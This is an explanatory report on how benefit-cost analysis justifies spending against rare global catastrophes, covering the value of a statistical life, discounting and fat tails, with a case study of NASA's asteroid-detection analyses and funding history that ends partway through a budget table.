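# How societies have justified spending on low-probability global catastrophes

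## What a benefit-cost case for a rare catastrophe consists of

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or cripples societies worldwide. A nuclear war between great powers, the impact of a large asteroid or a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19 could be one. An existential catastrophe is one in which humanity dies out, or civilisation collapses and never recovers. Such an event is very unlikely in any single year, so a government that pays for protection will see no return in most years. Benefit-cost analysis is the standard tool for deciding whether the spending is still worthwhile. It compares the money value of everything a measure achieves with everything it costs.

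Governments use benefit-cost analysis mainly for more ordinary decisions, such as limits on pollutants or plans for new roads. In the United States, presidential orders have required or encouraged it since the early 1980s. Executive Order 12866 requires a formal analysis for regulations with an expected economic impact of $100 million or more, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual for appraising public spending that the Treasury last updated in October 2026. A measure passes the test when total benefits exceed total costs, because the people who gain could then in principle compensate the people who lose. The test does not require them to do so, and EPA warns that it does not account for how gains and losses fall on different people.

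### The four inputs

A case for spending on a rare catastrophe needs four numbers: how likely the event is, how bad it would be, how much of the risk the money removes, and what the money costs. Probability and damage together give the expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over all outcomes, usually per year. The effectiveness of the spending (how much of the risk a given sum removes) turns that loss into a benefit:

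yearly benefit = yearly expected loss × share of the risk that the programme removes

The programme passes if this benefit exceeds its yearly cost.

An analyst can estimate the probability of a car crash from past records, but no such records exist for the largest catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, which have never happened. They therefore use near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology. The resulting estimates are imprecise. For a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, they cite 0.38% per year, which Luisa Rodriguez aggregated from expert forecasts, and a range of 0.02% to 0.5% per year from Martin Hellman, who considered only crises of the Cuban type. The top of Hellman's range is 25 times the bottom. Forecasts also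 cover different periods, so an analyst has to convert them. Toby Ord's 5% for a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years is about 0.05% a year if the risk is constant, since 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 is roughly 5%.

Shulman and Thornley answer that such estimates need not be accurate, because spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This is fair where benefits exceed costs many times over, but it doesn't help much in a close case or in choosing between two programmes that both pass the benefit-cost test.

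Damage usually means deaths, with economic losses added where somebody has estimated them. For an existential catastrophe, analysts must also decide whether to count the people who would then never be born. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often count them, which makes this loss far larger than everything else in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on this premise, because many people reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk. They think the deaths of people now alive are enough to justify far more spending than governments undertake.

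A benefit-cost case also needs an estimate of effectiveness, meaning how much the spending would reduce the risk. This is easy to overlook when the expected loss is large. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats effectiveness separately and splits it into the fraction of the risk that spending could ever remove and the rate at which spending removes that fraction. The risk that remains after a programme is the residual risk. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a programme prevented, so effectiveness has to be estimated from a model of how the programme works or from somebody's judgement. Costs are the most familiar input, although they can extend beyond a ministry's budget. EPA, for example, counts higher consumer prices as well as higher taxes.

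### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, analysts start with willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a given reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death divided by the size of the reduction.

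VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it will be. EPA stresses that the VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. To stop people from reading the number as a price on a life, the agency once proposed renaming it the value of mortality risk and stating it in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 in that unit, and the arithmetic would be the same. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that agencies estimate how many statistical lives a rule should save or extend and multiply that number by the VSL.

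Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from wages. If workers accept an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for an extra $1,000 a year, other things being equal, they value a statistical life at $10 million. Purchases of smoke detectors or optional car safety features show similar trade-offs, and researchers also survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk. Wage estimates can be wrong if workers don't know the risks or couldn't have taken safer jobs, and survey answers can be wrong because respondents don't have to pay what they say they would.

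EPA's default value of a statistical life (VSL) is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. It is based on 26 studies gathered by 1997, of which 21 were wage studies and five were surveys. The US Department of Transportation uses a higher figure. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise. In Britain, transport appraisals may value a statistical life in pounds, while health appraisals count quality-adjusted life years, as a panellist explains in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*.

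All these figures come from studies of other risks and are then applied to catastrophes. EPA (2024) explains that the VSL would ideally reflect the preferences of the people a policy affects, for the type of risk it reduces, but analysts rarely have the time and money for a new study, so they use existing estimates. People may well value avoiding some kinds of death more than others. EPA has judged the evidence sufficient to conclude that they will pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid a fatal accident, perhaps partly out of dread. A number that comes mostly from dangerous jobs is therefore only a rough guide to what people would pay to avoid dying in a pandemic. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that income matters too, so an American figure is not suitable for the whole world.

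By definition, the VSL also applies only to small changes in risk. EPA's rules typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 per year. If the risk in the example above were 1 in 10, simply multiplying would give a payment of $1 million per person, which most people do not have. Using the VSL for a large risk to everyone at once raises other difficulties, which matter most in the calculations for artificial intelligence.

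Agencies can also stop putting a money value on health benefits. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, January 2026) reported that EPA would do this when setting air pollution limits.

### A worked example

If an event has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 and would kill a billion people, it causes an expected 10,000 deaths a year. Suppose each statistical life is valued at $2 million, an illustrative figure well below those used in the United States because most of humanity is poorer than Americans. The expected loss is then $20 billion a year, and a programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $2 billion a year.

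Across 8 billion people, 10,000 expected deaths a year give each person an annual risk of 1.25 in a million. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $2 million, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth 25 cents a year to each person. The individual risk is small enough for the VSL to apply, even though the deaths would all come in one event.

The next table shows what the programme is worth per year when one input changes tenfold and the others stay put.

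| Input | Starting value | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1 in 100,000 | $0.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Deaths | 1 billion | $0.2 billion | Impossible: exceeds world population |
| Value per statistical life | $2 million | $0.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | One tenth | $0.2 billion | $20 billion (the whole risk) |

Since the inputs are multiplied, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold, and the result is only as reliable as the least certain input. The number of deaths has an upper limit and many studies have estimated the VSL, but there is often neither a long record nor an experiment from which to estimate probability and effectiveness. If both are ten times too high in the example, the programme is worth $20 million a year. Under the original estimates, the programme returns four dollars for each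 dollar spent if it costs $500 million a year, but at $5 billion a year its cost exceeds its benefits.

### Discounting

In the example, the benefit arrives in the same year as the cost. Many real programmes spend money well before they provide protection, so the analyst needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage used to reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a discount rate of r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t. The reasons for discounting include impatience and the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra dollar will mean less to them.

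| Discount rate | $1 billion in 50 years, today | $1 billion in 100 years, today | $2 billion every year for ever, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 million | $138 million | $100 billion |
| 3% | $228 million | $52 million | $67 billion |
| 3.5% | $179 million | $32 million | $57 billion |
| 7% | $34 million | $1.2 million | $29 billion |

The last column applies to a programme with a one-time cost that permanently reduces the example's risk by a tenth. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the programme's value by three and a half, which is small compared with the uncertainty about probability. The same change multiplies the value of preventing a single harm a century away by about 120.

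American rules on the discount rate have changed twice in three years. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, issues a document called Circular A-4 that tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 text prescribes two rates, 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced both with 2%. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) shows that the calculation started from the average yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years. For distant effects the rate fell gradually to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

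The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). President Trump ordered this in Executive Order 14192, and in response EPA changed the discount rate it tells its staff to use, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

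In April 2025, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which covers the benefit-cost analysis of federal programmes, and restored the 1992 text (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The rates that OMB (2026) published in March 2026 do not change this, because they apply to cost-effectiveness and lease-purchase studies, not to regulations or the benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

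Britain has moved the other way. University of York (2026) reported in November that the government has cut its headline rate to 3%, from the 3.5% in place since 2003, and will review it every five years.

The 2023 text of A-4 also differed in having agencies count effects on foreigners abroad in some cases. If Americans run the same risk as everyone else in the worked example, about 425 of the 10,000 expected deaths are American. Even if each of those deaths is valued at $14.2 million, removing a tenth of the risk is worth about $600 million a year to the United States, less than a third of what it is worth to the world. A country that counts only its own citizens will therefore turn down some programmes that would pass easily if all countries shared the cost.

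### Fat tails and exceedance probability

The worked example has only two outcomes, a billion deaths or none. Real hazards vary in severity, and analysts describe them by exceedance probability, the chance per year of an event at least as severe as a stated level. The table compares two invented hazards. The expected deaths in each row equal the chance of an event that reaches that row's level but not the next, multiplied by the row's death toll.

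| Deaths, at least | Hazard A: exceedance probability per year | Hazard A: expected deaths per year | Hazard B: exceedance probability per year | Hazard B: expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 1 in 100 | 8,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 999 | 1 in 500 | 16,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 2,500 | 32,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | Almost 0 | 1 in 12,500 | 80,000 |
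| All sizes | | About 10,900 | | 136,000 |

Hazard B has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to account for most of the expected loss. Well over half of its expected deaths come from events that happen once in 12,500 years on average, while nearly all of hazard A's come from the smallest events in the table.

A century of records would seldom be enough to distinguish the two hazards. Each causes an event with at least a million deaths about once in a hundred years, and even hazard B has an 82% chance of going a century without one that kills 10 million. Averaging the deaths in a record without such an event would badly understate the expected deaths from hazard B. The remedy is to fit a curve to the smaller events and extend it to larger ones, but the estimate then depends on the curve's shape where there are no data. If damage has no upper limit and the tail of the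 distribution is fat enough, the expected loss can be infinite, a problem that economists of climate change have had to address.

### Reasons and causes

A benefit-cost analysis gives a reason to spend, but the people who control the budget may just as easily vote for the spending because of a recent disaster or a determined legislator. U.S. federal rules allow spending decisions to depart from the analysis. OMB's circulars instruct executive agencies, but Congress appropriates the money, and EPA describes benefit-cost analysis as one input among many. Only one federal environmental statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for a formal analysis, and the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act prohibit one.

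A high benefit-cost ratio is therefore poor evidence of why a programme received funding. Better evidence comes from when the calculation appeared, when the funding was approved, and how much the budget changed. A calculation that appeared after the vote cannot have caused it, and one that appeared years earlier and led to no change in the budget was at least not enough by itself.

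## Asteroid detection: the benefit-cost case made for NASA

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Astronomers can count these objects, use the count to estimate how often one hits Earth, and calculate the future orbits of those they have found. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), an impact is the only natural disaster that technology could in theory prevent. Analysts therefore have more information about impacts than about most other rare catastrophes.

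Early estimates of the asteroid threat covered its probability and death toll. In 1992 the planetary scientist David Morrison reported to NASA that the smallest asteroid capable of causing a worldwide catastrophe was probably 1.5 to 2 kilometres across. According to NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), such an impact happens about once in a million years and could kill a billion people or more, an expected loss of around 1,000 deaths a year. That was a yearly risk of about 1 in 5.5 million for each of the roughly 5.5 billion people alive in 1992.

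Clark Chapman and Morrison made this kind of number easier to grasp in *Nature* in 1994 by comparing the chance of dying in an impact with the chances of dying in a tornado or a fireworks accident. The comparison did not address what protection would cost or how well it would work. Gregory Canavan addressed costs in a 1994 book chapter on detecting and intercepting near-Earth objects. In a 1995 paper, Canavan treated the economic loss from a global impact as a 20-year interruption of the world's output, a rule NASA later used.

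In 1998 NASA adopted the "Spaceguard goal" of finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than one kilometre by the end of 2008. The search went well, and in August 2002 the agency asked a team of scientists whether it should look for smaller objects too. The chairman, Grant Stokes, ran the LINEAR asteroid survey, which had found more than half of the hazardous objects then known, so some of the people evaluating a larger search might also have been the ones to build it. However, the team published its full calculation, and most of it can be checked by hand.

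### From a count of asteroids to yearly casualties

The team counted only potentially hazardous objects, whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's. It estimated their number with one formula, in which D is the diameter in kilometres:

number larger than D = 198 × D^(−2.354)

This gives 198 objects larger than one kilometre and about 20,000 larger than 140 metres. Each has, on average, an 8.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, so an object larger than 140 metres hits about once every 6,000 years and one larger than a kilometre about once every 600,000. The team left long-period comets out of the search goal because they add only about 1% to the risk and are hard to find early. But it thought that among objects more than five kilometres across, which could threaten human survival, comets might hit nearly as often as asteroids.

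The team then estimated casualties for each size of asteroid. For impacts on land, it took the radius of destruction from a published model of blasts. An asteroid 125 metres across destroys everything within about 35 kilometres, an area equal to 7.6 millionths of Earth's surface. If 6 billion people were spread evenly over the globe, about 45,000 of them would be in that area. Asteroids in this size class hit Earth at a rate of 0.00012 a year, so they cause about 5.5 expected deaths a year.

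When the team repeated the exercise with a population map to account for people being spread unevenly, only about a quarter of impacts killed anyone. An impact on land that kills at least one person happens about once in 1,500 years, and one that kills a million or more happens about once in 70,000 years.

For impacts at sea, the team counted the people living low enough and close enough to the shore for a tsunami to reach them. For the largest impacts, it assumed that dust and climate effects would kill 10% of humanity at a diameter of about 1.6 kilometres, rising in steps to 90% at 10 kilometres. The table shows the results, with the share the team expected to remain after five more years of the existing search.

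| Cause | Casualties per year, all objects | Casualties per year, undiscovered objects | Range for undiscovered objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast on land | 61 | 51 | 28 to 86 |
| Tsunami | 182 | 156 | 50 to 323 |
| Global climate effects | 1,011 | 88 | 3 to 695 |
| Total | 1,254 | 293 | 81 to 1,105 |

The team's total of 293 is slightly below the sum of the table's rows. Before any search, global effects accounted for four fifths of the expected casualties, as is typical of a fat-tailed risk. The Spaceguard search was on course to eliminate more than nine tenths of the expected casualties from global effects. Most of the remaining expected casualties came from smaller impacts that would devastate a region or a coastline, so the argument for the second search rested largely on preventing local disasters.

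### Costing the searches and valuing the benefit

The team simulated the existing LINEAR telescope and 28 search systems, ranging from a single one-metre telescope on the ground to space telescopes in Venus-like orbits. The simulation allowed for weather, moonlight and sky brightness. The cost estimates covered construction and ten years of operation, with a 25% reserve on everything except launch vehicles.

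A search can help in two ways. It can spot an object days to months before it hits, which leaves time to evacuate people but not to stop the impact. It can also build a catalogue, so that astronomers know of a collision years or decades ahead and somebody can deflect the object. The team gave each benefit its own formula, which it applied to each size class and each year:

warning benefit = W × C′ × hP

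cataloguing benefit = C × (hP + hI)

- W is the warning efficiency, the chance that the search detects an uncatalogued object on its final approach.
- C is completeness, the fraction of objects in the size class that astronomers have already catalogued.
- C′ is the fraction still missing, or 1 − C.
- hP is the yearly hazard to people, in dollars: expected casualties multiplied by the value of a statistical life (VSL).
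- hI is the yearly hazard to infrastructure, in dollars: the same number of people multiplied by a sum for lost output.

Warning saves only people, so the first formula does not include hI. As the catalogue fills up, C rises and C′ falls, so more of the benefit comes from cataloguing and less from warning. The cataloguing benefit continues after the telescopes shut down, because the orbits remain known.

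For hI the team used Canavan's rule. Twenty years of output per person came to $98,000 for the world and $734,000 for the United States. For hP it started from an American VSL of $6.96 million in 2003 dollars, give or take $4.6 million, and scaled it by income. The general form of this adjustment is

VSL abroad = American VSL × (income abroad ÷ American income)^e

where e, the income elasticity, expresses how strongly willingness to pay rises with income. The team assumed that it rises in proportion, so e is 1. With average world income at about 23% of American income, the worldwide VSL came to $1.6 million. An elasticity of 0.5 would have given $3.3 million, and 1.5 would have given less than $800,000.

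The following table shows some results for the team's central estimate of the hazard. The return is the net benefit divided by the cost, and the third column excludes impacts with global effects.

| Search system | Cost, $ million | Local and regional risk removed in 10 years | Return after 10 years | Return after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR, ten more years | 12.5 | 22% | 181 | 891 |
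| One 1-metre telescope, Hawaii | 31.6 | 61% | 131 | 1,053 |
| Two 4-metre telescopes, Hawaii | 150.4 | 82% | 29.5 | 277 |
| 1-metre telescope in low Earth orbit | 222.8 | 85% | 20.7 | 197 |
| 2-metre telescope in a Venus-like orbit | 373.5 | 94% | 11.9 | 126 |

Every system would pay for itself in its first year of operation under the central and high estimates of the hazard. Under the low estimate, some would take one or two years longer. The team recommended cataloguing 90% of hazardous objects larger than 140 metres, which would remove 90% of the risk from objects smaller than a kilometre and reduce expected casualties from about 300 a year to fewer than 30. It estimated the cost at $236 million to $397 million over 7 to 20 years.

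Simple arithmetic confirms the order of magnitude of the team's net benefits. Multiplying 293 casualties a year by $1.698 million (a life plus infrastructure) gives an expected loss of about $500 million a year. Removing 90% of that loss is worth about $450 million a year, more than the total cost of any system that met the goal. The team's table gives the telescope in low Earth orbit a net benefit of about $4.6 billion over ten years, or $460 million a year, which is close to this estimate.

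But these are average returns, and they are a poor guide to how much to spend. The one-metre telescope in Hawaii already produces a net benefit of about $4.1 billion in ten years. Choosing the orbiting telescope instead costs $191 million more and adds about $470 million, or roughly $2.50 for each extra dollar. That is still a good return, but it is far below the 20.7 in the table. (Over a century the extra spending looks much better, because the more complete catalogue continues to pay.)

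### Testing the assumptions

In the cataloguing formula, the benefit of a search includes the full benefit of preventing an impact. Prevention would also require a deflection mission, but the team did not estimate the mission's cost or its chance of success. The team wrote that there would "presumably" be years or decades in which to act.

The missing cost of a deflection mission probably matters little, because a mission is needed only if a search finds an object on course to hit Earth. The chance that an object larger than 140 metres will hit Earth in a given century is about 1.7%. Even at an illustrative $10 billion per deflection, the expected cost would be only about $1.7 million a year.

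Leaving out the chance that a deflection would succeed matters much more, because the whole benefit of cataloguing has to be multiplied by that chance. NASA has since tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into an asteroid moon about 150 metres across. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, the collision changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes, and a similar mission could plausibly stop an impactor of about the same size, given years to decades of notice. The test is good evidence that deflection would work on objects near the 140-metre limit, but weaker evidence that it would work on an asteroid one kilometre across, which has about 300 times the volume of the moon DART hit.

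The 2003 figures have a more serious problem in how they value tsunami casualties, which make up 53% of the remaining total. The team expected most people on threatened coasts to escape. It described these "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage and suggested that actual deaths might be 10% of that number, but it still valued each one as a lost life. If a tenth of the people affected die and all lose $98,000 in infrastructure, the average loss per person is $258,000 instead of $1.698 million. The yearly benefit of the search then falls from about $450 million to $250 million.

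The case for the 140-metre goal depends heavily on the risk of tsunamis. That risk is greatest from asteroids 200 to 300 metres across, while the risk from blasts on land is greatest at about 80 metres. In the sum of the team's figures for land alone, objects larger than 140 metres account for only about two fifths of the remaining risk. A team that expected little harm from tsunamis would have had reason to look for smaller asteroids or put more weight on short-term warning.

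The next table shows the yearly benefit of removing 90% of the remaining risk under different assumptions, compared with a cost of about $12 million a year ($236 million spread over 20 years). It does not adjust for the years when the catalogue is still incomplete or count the benefits that continue after the search ends. The 5% chance of success is a placeholder from a later estimate by the researcher Toby Newberry.

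| Assumption | Yearly benefit, $ million | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's central case | 450 | 38 |
| Tsunami casualties valued mostly as property | 250 | 21 |
| Low estimate of the hazard | 124 | 10 |
| Only American casualties count, at American values | About 90 | 8 |
| Protection succeeds 5% of the time | 22 | 2 |
| 5% success, and tsunami casualties valued mostly as property | 12 | 1 |

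The search passes nearly all of these tests, some by a wide margin. The benefit falls to the level of the cost only when two severe corrections are applied together. The United States could also have justified paying for the whole search out of self-interest.

The cost estimate was less robust. As *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010) recounts, NASA found in 2007 that planned surveys could find 83% of objects 140 metres across by 2026, and that reaching 90% by 2020 would cost a further $800 million to $1 billion. Part of the increase came from the earlier deadline. Still, a search costing $1 billion over 20 years works out at $50 million a year, which fails the last two tests in the table.

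Discounting mainly affects the returns over a century. The team described its totals as present values, but its spreadsheet adjusts only for inflation, at 2.9% a year. In one run, for a one-metre telescope under the low estimate of the hazard, the catalogue is worth $69.5 million in 2003 dollars every year after the search ends, or $6.95 billion over a hundred years. Discounted to the end of the search, that total falls to $2.2 billion at a real rate of 3% and $1 billion at 7%. The ten-year returns would fall by less than half even at 7%, so the choice of rate does not change whether the search was worthwhile.

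Valuing lives by income raises an ethical objection as well as a technical one. A lower figure for poorer countries follows from the definition of willingness to pay, but it makes an average death count for less than a quarter as much as an American one. The team applied the same $1.6 million to every casualty, wherever the asteroid fell, so its calculation does not favour rich regions over poor ones. When it used American values for everybody in a separate run, the ten-year return on the telescope in low Earth orbit rose from 20.7 to 96.4.

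The income scaling is also inconsistent. World income is about 23% of American income in the VSL calculation, but the two infrastructure figures imply only 13%. The VSL calculation may have used an income measure that adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, which gives a higher ratio. Using 13% would have valued a life at about $930,000. None of this changes whether a search that returns $38 per dollar spent is worth funding, but it can for a more expensive search.

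### The 2017 update

Congress wrote the team's goal into law in 2005, and a decade later NASA asked a new team, again under Stokes, to answer the same questions. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) used the same method with better data, and nearly every input had changed.

| | 2003 report | 2017 report |
|---|---|---|
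| Remaining casualties per year | About 300, in 2008 | About 180, in 2023 |
| Share from blasts on land | 17% | 5% |
| Share from tsunamis | 53% | Under 1% |
| Share from global effects | 30% | 95% |
| Casualties per year after the search | Under 30 | Under 80 |
| Cost of the search | $236 million to $397 million | $750 million to $2 billion |
| Duration | 7 to 20 years | 9 to 25 years |

There turned out to be far fewer small asteroids than the first team had thought. The 2003 formula for all near-Earth asteroids implies about 96,000 larger than 140 metres, while the 2017 estimate was about 25,000. Better models of damage, especially from small objects and tsunamis, also contributed. The first team had known of the planetary scientist Jay Melosh's argument that waves from small impacts would break over the continental shelf, which would substantially reduce their height at the coast.

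Stokes and colleagues also valued the benefit differently, using a newer value of a statistical life, adding a value for injuries, and counting property that was damaged but not destroyed. They valued the remaining risk at $757 million a year, or about $4.2 million per casualty, two and a half times the 2003 figure. Costs rose partly because NASA's formal cost estimates had become more conservative. The team also concluded that the search could not meet the goal without a space telescope. Inflation at the first report's rate of 2.9% would have raised the original cost range only to about $350 million to $590 million.

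Stokes and colleagues concluded that the benefits still well exceeded the costs, though the margin in their summary figures is much smaller than before. Cutting casualties from 180 to 80 a year is worth about $420 million a year, so the search must run at full effect for two to five years to repay its cost.

Between 2003 and 2017, the 140-metre goal stayed the same, but the argument for it shifted from mainly regional disasters back to global catastrophe. By 2017, land blasts and tsunamis made up only about 6% of the remaining risk. If they account for the same share of the dollar value, removing 90% of this local and regional risk is worth about $40 million a year, and the cheapest system would need 18 years to repay its cost from that benefit alone. The rest of the benefit comes from the few large asteroids that a search for small ones would also find.

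The case therefore rests on the least certain part of the calculation. In the 2003 report, estimates of the remaining casualties from global effects ranged from 3 to 695 a year when the impact energy needed to cause those effects was raised or lowered by a factor of four. Other experts have estimated fewer deaths than the 2017 team. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 2010 National Research Council estimate of fewer than 100 deaths a year from all remaining asteroids.

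The search for potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres is perhaps half finished. According to *Enabling tomorrow's planetary defence and space resource economy* (2026), astronomers knew of 40,099 near-Earth asteroids in November 2025, including 2,513 in this group. If about a fifth of the 25,000 asteroids in the 2017 estimate are potentially hazardous, there are about 5,000 to find in total.

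### What past searches bought, and what the next ones would buy

A search that finds no asteroid on course for Earth has saved nobody, at least in hindsight. Its value lies in the chance, before anyone looked, that it would find one. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, applied this reasoning to the surveys that have already taken place. The formula is

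cost per expected life saved = cost ÷ (P × D × A)

where P is the probability of an impact in the next century as it stood before the search, D is the number of deaths it would cause, and A is the chance that early detection averts them. For asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres, Newberry used a probability of 1 in 5,000 and 1.9 billion deaths, a quarter of the average world population over the century. With a 5% chance of averting the deaths, the surveys saved 19,000 lives in expectation. They cost about $600 million, or $31,600 per life. This is less than a hundredth of the VSL used by American agencies, and even a success rate of 1% would leave the cost below $160,000.

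Newberry also considered human extinction, assuming that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more has a 1% chance of causing it. If humanity would otherwise stay on Earth and number about 10^14 future people, detection costs $18,000 per life saved, which is similar to the figure that excludes future people. If humanity would otherwise spread through the solar system, each dollar saves about 500 million future lives. These results differ only because they assume different numbers of future people, which is a good reason to prefer the estimate based on people who would be alive at the time of impact.

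Finding the remaining large asteroids would bring much less benefit. Newberry cites a remaining risk of 1 in 120,000 per century, or about 16,000 expected deaths, and assumes that $1.2 billion would reduce it to nearly zero, at about $75,000 per life. This second calculation, however, leaves out the 5% chance of success. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, which is still well below the American VSL but close to NASA's worldwide value from 2003.

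*Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a newer analysis by Palley, Jose and colleagues, assesses two telescopes. It uses a decision tree with more than 200 branches, which sets out possible events, such as the size of an asteroid, where it lands and whether anyone sees it in time, and gives each a probability. It then calculates how high the value of a statistical life (VSL) must be for each telescope to be worth its cost. This avoids having to choose a VSL at the start and shows readers how much the result depends on it.

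The Darden School of Business, where one of the authors teaches, reports the main results. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which opened in 2025, has an estimated cost of $700 million to build and operate, and could detect up to 90% of the asteroids. It is worth the money if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA plans to launch in 2027, would cost another $800 million and speed up the search. Adding it is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $3 million. The first threshold may be too high, since Rubin also does other scientific work and its whole cost need not be counted against asteroid detection.

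Palley and colleagues also disagree with the 2017 team about which sizes of asteroid pose the greater threat. They found that asteroids of 500 metres or more now pose less of a threat in total than those of 140 metres or less, because astronomers have found almost all of the large ones and almost none of the estimated 150,000 small ones. The disagreement affects what to build, because small asteroids are harder to catalogue and more likely to arrive with little warning.

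Both telescopes easily pass the benefit-cost test at $14.2 million per life, the value the US Department of Transportation now uses for Americans. Rubin also passes at the worldwide figure of $1.6 million from 2003. Adjusted for two decades of inflation, that figure is about $3 million, roughly the minimum NEO Surveyor needs to pass.

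## Asteroid detection: how the programme got its money

In 2003, NASA's own benefit-cost analysis supported a search for asteroids larger than 140 metres, but the agency's budget for finding them barely changed until the 2010s. Part of the reason is that Congress gives an agency its tasks in authorization acts and its money in separate yearly appropriations acts, usually after the president has sent a budget request. For about twenty years, Congress kept giving NASA new tasks in asteroid detection but very little money to carry them out.

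### Mandates without money

In 1989 an asteroid now called Asclepius passed close to Earth. The following year Congress told NASA to study how to search for such objects, which led to David Morrison's 1992 report. In 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and the House of Representatives asked for a programme to find near-Earth objects larger than one kilometre. NASA started that survey in 1998, the year Hollywood released *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*. NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year on it for the next twelve years.

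Another alarm came in 2004, when astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid about as big as the Empire State Building. For a few days that December, they put its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 at almost 3%. A year later Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, named after a congressman who had promoted asteroid searches in the 1990s. The act gave NASA 15 years to find, track and catalogue 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, the size limit the 2003 team had recommended.

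Congress did not say where the money would come from. The cheapest search that the 2003 team considered adequate would have cost about $12 million a year, but NASA went on spending about $4 million. Casey Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the $4 million was about 0.02% of the agency's spending and less than the travel budget of its headquarters staff.

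The benefit-cost analysis therefore seems to have influenced the target but not the budget. The calculation did not change between 2005 and 2010, and its central estimate was $38 of benefit per dollar spent, far above break-even.

### Three budgets from the National Research Council

In early 2010 a committee of scientists and engineers tried to work out the best way to reach the 2005 goal. Its report, the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), describes what each of three yearly budgets could buy but, unusually for this subject, does not recommend a sum. The committee called its choice of budgets somewhat arbitrary. It had decided that nobody could define "optimal" in a way that everyone would accept, and it set aside the cost estimates it had commissioned because most of the technology was immature and early estimates are notoriously unreliable.

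| Yearly budget | What it would buy | Effect on the 2005 goal |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys, radar observations and a little research | NASA never reaches it |
| $50 million | All of the above, plus support for a large telescope on the ground | NASA probably reaches it by 2030 |
| $250 million | All of the above, plus backup searches from the ground or space and a spacecraft to test deflection | NASA reaches it with a margin of safety |

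Funding would have to continue for about four years at the $50 million level and somewhat under a decade at the $250 million level. The list leaves out the value of the lives at stake, so it cannot show whether any of the three budgets is worth its cost. But a budget official could see from it that current spending would never satisfy the law, and how much it would cost to do so.

### What the money followed

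Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, compared NASA's requests with what the agency received. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and each fiscal year begins the previous October.

| Fiscal year | Request | Actual | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid; National Research Council report |
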